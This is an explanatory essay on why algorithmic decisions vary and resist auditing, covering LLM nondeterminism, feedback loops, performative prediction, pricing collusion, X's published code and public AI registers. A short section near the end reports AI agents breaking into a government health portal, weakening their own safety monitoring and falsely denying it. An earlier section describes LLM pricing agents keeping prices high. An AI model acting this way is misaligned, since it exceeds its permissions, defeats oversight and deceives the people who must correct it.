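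Other researchers think that arbitrariness can wrong someone even when only one institution is involved. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment and to informed consent, and that they can hardly consent to a diagnosis that depends on a random starting number. Singh and Castillo appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Prisoners usually cannot see the scoring rule, so they do not know when an equally good model would have rated them a lower risk and cannot contest their score on that basis. Marx and colleagues think that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which people saw such arbitrariness as unfair.

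Much of this dispute depends on whether the person can go elsewhere. A borrower can try another bank, but a prisoner has only one prison system, and a patient may never get a second scan. Creel and Hellman's argument is therefore more convincing for loans and jobs than for parole or medical treatment. It also matters whether a model's score changes what people decide. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested this in college admissions by showing reviewers scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random.

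### One language model, many answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one, usually partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, the same question often gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the cause to how computers add numbers.

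The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 and 4 first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep many more digits, but the order can still change the result. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all very close to zero.

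A common explanation was that the many processors in a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical every time. The order of addition changes mainly because the number of other users changes:

1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch. The busier the server, the larger the batch.
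2. In a large batch, each processor can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. In a small batch some processors would have nothing to do, so the software splits a long sum among several of them and combines the partial results.
3. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions, and with it the rounding.
4. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores of 7.3012 and 7.3011. A tiny rounding difference can reverse them, and the model then writes the other token.
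5. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers can go on to differ completely.

The server would produce the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But users do not know what other people are asking, so the variation looks random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-weight version of Qwen3 at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then rewrote parts of the software so that it added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

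Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, but a similar change could turn an approval into a refusal. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how often changes in arithmetic alter decisions about people. They had a language model with four billion weights make 204,204 yes-or-no predictions from records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, three graphics chips gave the same decisions as a more precise reference calculation. A faster mode, which some common software switches on by default, changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, and only some of the same people were affected on both. Everyone affected was close to the decision threshold.

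Developers can remove this kind of nondeterminism if they accept slower answers. In a speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with its first fixed-order version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a later version for SGLang, a program that runs language models. This fixed mode was about 34 per cent slower on average. In one test of 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the fixed mode produced one. LMSYS recommends the fixed mode mainly for debugging and for work that others need to reproduce. An agency that uses a language model to assess claims would have a similar reason to accept the delay, since it may have to reproduce a decision on appeal.

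### Several versions at once

Two people can also get different answers because they are using different versions of the system, which a fixed order of addition does not prevent. Suppose the bank wants to test whether a stricter limit would reduce its losses. It sends one applicant in ten, chosen at random, to a version that lends only below a 12 per cent risk of default, and keeps the limit at 15 per cent for everyone else. Whether an applicant with a 13 per cent risk gets a loan now depends on chance. Online companies routinely run such side-by-side trials, often many at a time. Ten independent trials with two options each make 1,024 possible combinations, so someone who asks to inspect "the algorithm" may see a combination that few customers were given.

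Updates cause a similar problem over time. A supplier can replace the model behind an online service without changing the service's name or telling its users. Even if the new model is more accurate on average, some people may get a worse answer. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one, average accuracy on chest X-rays barely changed, from 83.0 to 82.8 per cent, but about 5 per cent of the images switched between unanimous agreement among the 50 models and disagreement. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, and 31 per cent of the images switched. Singh and Castillo describe how an update could affect a prisoner whose risk is reassessed every six months. If the new model gives less weight to education, a prisoner who has spent those months studying may see no improvement in the score.

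The same model can give different answers depending on how its weights are stored. Operators often store them with fewer digits to save memory and time. When Zhang and Chu ran a model with 24 billion weights in an eight-bit format, it classified 54 per cent of people as employed, compared with 45 per cent under strict arithmetic. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the study's limit of 5, so the model passed. When they made both versions classify the same number of people as employed, the eight-bit gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again. Both versions had the same name, so an inspector would need to know the number format as well as the model.

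Personal settings make comparison even harder. Two people may type the same question into a chatbot that also takes account of their language, location or what they asked last week. The same model may then receive different input for each person, and neither person sees all of it. Systems that learn from their users' clicks can also change without an engineer releasing an update.

Companies choose to run trials, make updates and personalise results, and they could avoid all three for decisions that matter. Going years without updates would have drawbacks, however. RisCanvi often lacked recent training data, and the models that Singh and Castillo trained on fuller records identified far more of the people who reoffended. Singh and Castillo also note that the European Union's AI Act requires periodic evaluation of high-risk systems, which may make retraining necessary.

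A company can still number its versions, announce changes and store the version, settings and full input with every decision. If it also makes the system do its arithmetic the same way every time, an inspector can run the same case again and get the same answer. Without those records, a bank that refuses an applicant in March may not be able to find out in June which version of its system produced the refusal.

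## How users, data and other programs change what an algorithm does

A bank that stores every version of its model, with the full input for each decision, can rerun last year's cases exactly. But its files don't include rival lenders' software or next year's applicants, who may behave differently once they know how the bank scores them. Much of what surprises people about algorithms comes from outside the program. A careful reader of the code could have foreseen more of it in some cases than in others.

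### Records that follow the patrols

Police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used PredPol, a program that uses crime records to suggest where to send officers. Officers then record the crimes they find where they patrol, and the program learns from those records. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from or acts on.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball to decide where their one officer goes, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. Ensign and colleagues proved that if a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime and a visit to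 B an 11 per cent chance, the process eventually sends every patrol to B.

A simplified version that uses averages instead of chance shows how this happens. A police force makes 1,000 patrols a month. It splits them evenly in the first month, then divides them each month in proportion to the crimes it recorded the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
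|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 37 | 31 | 969 | 3 | 107 |

Ensign and colleagues think each district's share of patrols should match its share of crime. The patrols in the second month meet that standard exactly. But the force then treats the crimes that B's extra patrols found as evidence of extra crime, so the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth every month.

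The speed of the drift depends on how far back the program's records go. If the force used all its records since the start, patrols would drift in the same direction, but B would take about 70 years to get twice as many as A. The proof shows where the process ends, but a force that uses many years of records from districts with similar crime rates might never notice the drift. If the two crime rates are equal, the urn settles on a split that depends on the starting records and on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

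Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, comparing the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but the urn model sent it all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported, which do not depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not remove it. PredPol itself, retrained each day on the previous 180 days of records, gave estimates that varied widely between runs and did not settle on the right split.

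Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled districts. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the police drop 90 per cent of the crimes that patrols discover there, and only 10 per cent of those they discover in B. In the simulations, this brought the estimates close to the true split and required no change to PredPol itself. The method assumes that patrols find crime, and residents report it, at the true rates, but the researchers concede that considerable evidence contradicts this.

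PredPol's designers had published its formula, which estimates each area's crime rate from past incidents and gives recent ones more weight. A reader who asked where the incidents came from could have suspected a feedback loop. To work out its size, the reader would also have needed to know the true crime rates, which the program was supposed to estimate, and how the police used the predictions.

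### Predictions that change what they predict

The policing loop distorts crime records, but in other loops the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their definition starts from the weights of a model, θ. When an institution uses the model, some mix of people and outcomes results, which they write as D(θ). Ordinary machine learning treats this mix as fixed, but here it changes with the weights. If ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z, the performative risk is

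PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its use produces, so that retraining on those data would return the same weights.

Suppose that 8 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate. The bank charges more interest when it predicts more risk, and the added interest raises the default rate by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point of predicted risk. The bank's first model predicts that 8 per cent will default, and 9.6 per cent do. The retrained model predicts 9.6 per cent, and 9.92 per cent default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10 per cent. The model is then stable. *Revisiting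 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data produced under a stable model cannot show that the model is less than optimal. An inspector who compared the predictions with the outcomes would find no fault, although the added interest caused a fifth of the defaults.

Stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. If the bank measures error by squaring the gap between prediction and outcome, the stable model's average error is 0.09. A model that predicted no risk would understate the risk but have a smaller average error, 0.08, because the low interest rate would keep defaults at 8 per cent.

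Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too sharply to changes in the model. Without these conditions, it can fail to settle. For example, suppose 1,000 drivers use a road, but traffic forecasts deter some of them, so that the number of cars is 1,000 minus the forecast. A forecast of 300 brings 700 cars. After retraining, the model forecasts 700, which brings 300 cars, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) extends the theory to drawing statistical conclusions during this kind of retraining.

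A reader of the bank's code would find θ but not D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the institution does not know D(θ) either. The bank could estimate D(θ) by offering similar borrowers different rates and waiting to see who defaults.

### People who respond to a score or a ranking

People also change their behaviour to get a better result, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction. The borrower with one missed payment, debts worth 0.4 of income and three years at the same address has a predicted risk of 20 per cent, above the bank's limit of 15. The predicted risk falls to 14 per cent if the borrower either pays the debts down to 0.25 of income or falsely claims to have lived at the address for seven years. Paying down the debts probably makes the borrower safer to lend to, whereas the false claim only improves the score. If many applicants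 exaggerate, a long stay will stop being a sign of reliability, and the next round of training will reduce its weight. A long stay will then lower the predicted risk by less, even for applicants who told the truth.

Website owners have done the same with search engines. In the original version of PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998, a page's score is

0.15 + 0.85 × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of each page's score divided by its number of links)

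Under PageRank, a shop's page with no incoming links scores 0.15. If the owner sets up 100 empty pages, each with a single link to the shop, each passes on 0.85 × 0.15, and the shop's score rises to 12.9, 86 times as high. Anyone could have worked this out from the formula, and many did, but they could not have worked out from it how many others would try the same thing. PageRank treated a link as a sign that somebody valued a page, and this became less true as people began making links to improve their rankings. Google has changed its ranking many times since, partly in response.

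Others used Google's ranking for purposes other than selling. From 2003, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to the official biography of President George W. Bush until the page became the top result for that phrase. Some users of video platforms resist the software by writing "unalive" instead of "kill", because they believe that it demotes posts containing the usual word. Even if they are wrong, a filter trained on the old vocabulary will now miss their posts.

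Published code can help a reader foresee how people might cheat, so operators often want to keep the code secret. It is much less useful for predicting jokes and new slang, which depend on what users happen to want.

### Two price rules and a book about flies

In April 2011 a biologist in Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the prices change. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

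One round of this multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

so they grew by about 27 per cent a day. When Eisen recognised the pattern, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give 3,536,675.57 × 1.2684⁸, or about $23.7 million. With the unrounded factors, the result is within $100 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93, which The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) also dates to 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. A climb from $134.97 to the peak would take about 51 rounds, so the spiral may have run for some seven weeks before anybody at either company noticed.

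Eisen thought profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. His preferred explanation for bordeebook's higher price was that it did not own the book, so the price had to cover buying profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, plus a margin.

Each seller's pricing rule makes sense alone. Prices spiral upwards whenever the product of the two sellers' factors is greater than 1, and against a rival that charges 0.9983 times its price, a seller needs a markup of only slightly more than about 0.17 per cent for this to happen. Someone reading only one seller's code would have seen a multiplication with no upper limit on the price, but would have needed the other seller's factor to know that this flaw mattered. Knowing both factors, Eisen predicted the next price to five significant digits without seeing any code.

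### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a similar interaction among far more programs briefly disrupted the US stock market. At about 2:40 pm, the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, lost 5 per cent in five minutes. It recovered over the next ten minutes, while the prices of hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny or less, and then rebounded. The SEC, which regulates shares, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, released their joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

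Their staff found that at 2:32 a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. This is sensible if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

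The SEC's Gregg Berman, who worked on the investigation, described the crash in an October speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). He said that offers to buy E-Mini contracts fell from about 100,000 in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40, and to only about 1,000 roughly four minutes later. The offers closest to the current price had stayed steady for most of the afternoon, so traders who watched only those had little warning. The price did not simply follow the large sell order, since about half of the order's 75,000 contracts were sold after 2:45, while the market was recovering. Berman's explanation is that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this took a few minutes to spread.

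The crash spread to shares partly because people doubted their own machines. Firms told the investigators that they could not tell whether prices were really moving so fast or their data were faulty, so they traded less or stopped. At one point Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent, and buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million to buy them at that price. The shares fell to 36 per cent below their starting price and then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes. High-frequency traders sold along with everyone else as prices fell. Berman rejected both the view that they had directly caused the crash and the view that they steadied the market.

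Anyone who read the selling program beforehand could have objected that it had no price limit. But they could not have told from its code how many buyers would remain at 2:40, or what rules would make other firms' systems shut down. Even afterwards, with legal powers and a dedicated team, the SEC needed about three months to assemble the share-trading data, because every exchange kept its records in a different format. As a first remedy, the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a share whose price had moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The pauses worked without anyone having to predict how many buyers would remain or when other systems would shut down. Berman admitted that such limits treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause.

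### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, but a pricing program can also learn from its results. Economists worry that such programs will learn not to compete. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day when both charge a high price and $60 when both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $140 on the first day, but then its rival cuts too and both earn $60. Undercutting gains the shop $40 once but loses it $40 every day afterwards. Two shopkeepers who see this may keep their prices high without speaking to each other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that US law generally allows this because unlawful collusion requires an agreement.

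In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that when simple learning programs competed in a simulated market, their prices settled above the competitive level. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation, sometimes tries a price at random, and corrects its estimates. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how a program responded to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price and then slowly raising it again.

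Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. One objection was that learning took about a million rounds, or 114 years if prices change once an hour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that sellers use Q-learning much, and cites experiments in which enough random exploration removed the effect. According to *Learning to Charge More*, programs that learn only from the prices they actually charge can keep prices near the monopoly level, while those that also calculate what other prices would have earned tend to compete. The objection about speed has since weakened, because *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

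*Learning to Charge More* cites a 2024 study of real petrol stations, in which pricing software raised profit margins only where a station had local competition. This is what one would expect if the software softened competition, since a station without rivals has nobody to coordinate with. The result does not show how the software might have done so.

Language models can set prices above the competitive level without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperation or mention that the competitor was a program. The agents could see each other's prices but had no other way to communicate. Prices rose above the competitive level both when the instructions repeated that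 profit was the goal and when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The first set of instructions led to substantially higher prices, and to profits close to those of a monopolist.

The agents wrote plans for themselves between rounds, and some of these included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether the warnings had any effect, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with such a warning, and ran the simulation from there. The agent then set higher prices. In a later version of the study, they got similar overall results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

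How well this applies to ordinary markets is disputed, because real competitors are seldom identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
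| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size hardly affected them, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Fish and colleagues report that their result held when firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so the two studies, both simulations, do not entirely agree.

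Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way a seller connects a model to the market also affects prices. They studied a market in which two firms sell identical products and the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Most standard learning programs end up charging little more than cost in such a market. Language model agents kept prices high when they read the full history of both firms' prices and set one price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents read only a summary and, every 25 rounds, gave a set of probabilities from which the software drew prices.

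None of these programs contained an instruction to keep prices high. A regulator who read the code of a Q-learning program would find a routine for estimating profits, and one who read a language model's instructions would find a request to earn as much as possible in the long run. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs more than the instructions and the underlying model. The auditor would have to run the complete pricing system for many rounds against the kinds of competitor it is likely to face.

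### Agents that act by themselves

A pricing agent can only choose a number, but other agents can search the web, write programs and use other people's computer systems. In these agents, a language model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input, so the agent's behavior depends on what it encounters.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task gained access to the Medicare Statistics Portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The government learned of this only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way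 too long" to disclose it (quoted in Kobie, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays and worries in Canberra too.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October the company described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents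 had pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI had the weights, the instructions and the records of what these agents did, and it still could not fully explain their behaviour afterwards. An outsider probably could not have predicted it from the code, because nothing in a request for health research refers to breaking into a government portal, and the portal was not part of OpenAI's software. A record of an agent's actions can establish what happened, but the owner of the affected system can act on it only after someone shares it, which took about three months in the Medicare case.

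## What published code, models and registers reveal

An organisation that agrees to disclose its algorithm can publish the source code, a trained model with its data, or a short description in a public register. Readers can learn very different things from each, and organisations often give reasons for publishing less.

### X's recommendation code

Twitter, now X, published part of the code behind its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw no sign that the code was fake but described it as highly redacted and incomplete. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who called it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (GitHub is a site where programmers share code).

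For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, and so on. X multiplies each probability by a number of points and adds up the results:

score = (points for a like × probability of a like) + (points for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

X's engineers choose how many points each type of action gets, while the weights inside the model come from training. In 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (13.5 points versus 0.5).

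Suppose a holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while a quarrelsome post has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply. With the 2023 points, the photo scores 0.235 and the quarrelsome post 0.29, so the quarrelsome post ranks higher. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that by August 2026 X had cut the value of a reply to 5 points. The photo then scores 0.15 and the quarrelsome post 0.12, so the photo ranks higher. The points are therefore worth publishing, but they go out of date. Soon after the first release, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that platforms change such numbers often and that X had already updated the file once.

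Readers of the 2023 code also found features X had not advertised. If an author paid for a blue checkmark, the code multiplied their score by four for followers and by two for everyone else. It also labelled posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans. The company said it used these labels only for statistics, and it soon deleted them. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Wiedemann nevertheless regards the early code as direct evidence of a preference for Musk's posts.

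*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) is the most thorough reading so far. It examines the version of the code that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each step backwards until they found either the code responsible or a reference to something X had not published. They used a language model to help trace the references and checked its results themselves. The table follows one reply by a paying author on its way to a user who does not follow that author.

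| Step | What readers can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts | About 35 sources of posts from accounts the user does not follow | Which sources are on, and how many posts each supplies |
| First filters | The reply must be less than 48 hours old and new to the user | Nothing |
| Adding information | Requests for the author's paid status and for labels from Grok, X's language model | The services that supply them |
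| Scoring | The model predicts 15 kinds of engagement | The model and the real points |
| Adjusting | The score is multiplied by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 because the user does not follow the author | Whether X actually uses 0.75 |
| Last filters | Posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence drop out | How Grok decides, and whether the filters are on |

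Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such gaps in the code that assembles the feed. All 30 published point values were zero, because X set the real ones elsewhere. Readers could therefore see which reactions X tried to predict but not which ones it rewarded. X no longer applied its fixed boosts for paying authors. Instead, the ranking model received the author's paid status as an input, and only X could determine whether this raised or lowered a score.

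Some of the published code was misleading. The 2025 release still contained unused parts of the 2023 system, with 36 references to settings that no longer existed. Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these as further gaps if they had not checked which code could still run. They also found a label for each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label did not affect recommendations, and the rest of the release was consistent with that. But the system could record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it had shown each user, and the code did not show whether X had turned this feature on or how it used the counts.

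In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not study. Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). A trained model had taken over much of the work of hand-written rules, which is why Wiedemann considers the new code less transparent than it looks. The computer scientist John Thickstun, quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), called the code "redacted", like the 2023 version. In May, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) added a version of the ranking process that outsiders could run from start to finish.

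On 13 August 2026, X released much more, including the actual points, the filters and the model's configuration, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The code was 10 to 15 times larger than before, and active users could download a file of the labels X had applied to their accounts and posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. The release closed what had probably been the most important of the 13 gaps.

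People who regularly read X's published code can now follow changes almost as they happen. Mick, who reads every release with the help of a language model, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in early December. Relative to a like, however, the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79, because the value of a like rose from 0.5 points, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, to 0.708. The December release also contained code that gives a post no points for replies if X has labelled it as fishing for them. Mick could not confirm that this was in force, because one switch was missing from the public code.

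Even with every switch, a reader would also need the user's history and all the posts competing for a place in the feed to do what Musk promised in 2023. Outsiders also cannot tell from the code alone whether X actually runs it. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish the company's entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

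### Rotterdam's model and its data

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, had asked agencies across Europe for similar systems, and most refused or released very little. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse and its partners, including the magazine *WIRED*, obtained the code, the trained model and the training data, and they published their analysis in March 2023.

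The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, children, command of Dutch and caseworkers' opinions of the recipient. From this list alone, a reader could have objected to many of the inputs but could not have known which ones mattered. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of questions in which the answer to one determines the next. The same fact could therefore raise one person's score and lower another's, depending on the other facts about them.

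The reporters could run the model, so they did not need to read all 500 trees. They changed one characteristic of a recipient at a time and recorded how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch tended to raise it.

The code and training data helped explain why the scores were unreliable, which a recipient could not have learned from the final score alone. The model was trained on data from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. Officials had not picked all of them at random, so the scores could reflect the suspicions behind earlier investigations. For some of the caseworkers' written comments, the code recorded only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

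Access to the model and data let the reporters demonstrate the discrimination publicly, but Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, the year its own audit office warned of biased results. The files did not show how investigators treated the people the model flagged, so the reporters also interviewed recipients.

Few cities could post such material online. The data described the health, relationships and finances of thousands of poor people, some of whom would still have been recognisable without their names. A city could more safely give the data to a few vetted investigators and publish their findings.

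### Public registers

Registers avoid this privacy problem by publishing descriptions of systems. In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first register of the AI systems its departments use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, counting the standard fields and coding the descriptions for what departments disclosed about data, staff, rules and uncertainty.

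Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appeared in the register. About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees, and 44 per cent were still in development. Departments had built 43 per cent of the systems themselves and obtained 38 per cent from outside suppliers. Microsoft had supplied 46 systems. Twenty-one per cent of the systems were listed as using personal information, and 24 per cent of the entries did not specify the data used.

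A member of parliament could use these counts to ask why so many departments depend on one foreign company. But Das and colleagues found that the entries described software and expected savings in much more detail than the work of the people who use the software. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, helps flag high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a match, so a traveller cannot learn from it whether a match leads to an extra question or a compulsory search.

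Departments rarely described staff training, and many entries mentioned no possible errors. Staff may still be trained, since Das and colleagues studied the register and not the offices. They call such omissions "bureaucratic silences" and argue that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than a source of decisions people might want to dispute.

A register can also omit a system altogether. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to summarise visa applications so that officers can decide them faster. Lawyers have complained that it encourages generic refusals. Das and colleagues could not find it in the register under that name. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department regards Chinook as a spreadsheet tool, not AI, which is probably why it is missing. A register of AI systems may therefore leave out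 simpler software that affects people's lives more than the systems it lists.

The visa study examines a different system, which sorts applications for temporary visas by complexity and automatically approves eligibility for some of the simple ones. The government had published an impact assessment and an expert review. These documents showed that the model was a decision tree, that the department had kept this design because it was easy to explain, and that only officers could refuse an application. But only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk called for a long answer, and many of the supporting documents were not public.

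Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by subject, and the researchers closely read the three groups specifically about temporary visas, about 5 per cent of the total. In one post, a traveller had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover in Canada, and an officer had refused the visa because of insufficient funds. The person posting asked, "Is this not enough?" Others compared waiting times or wondered whether a US visa would help.

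The researchers describe three mismatches between the documents and the applicants' experience:

- Officials could inspect the system's logic, but applicants had to guess what counted by comparing cases.
- Officials described one procedure for everyone, but applicants thought that nationality and place of application affected their treatment.
- The assessment rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but a long wait could cost an applicant a job or keep parents away from the birth of a grandchild.

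The sample is small, and people who post on such forums may have had unusually bad experiences. The posts cannot show that the sorting system caused any particular refusal, because officers make every decision to refuse. Publishing the whole decision tree would not have answered the stopover question, which was about an officer's judgement. The applicant needed the officer's reasons, regardless of what right to an explanation the law provides.

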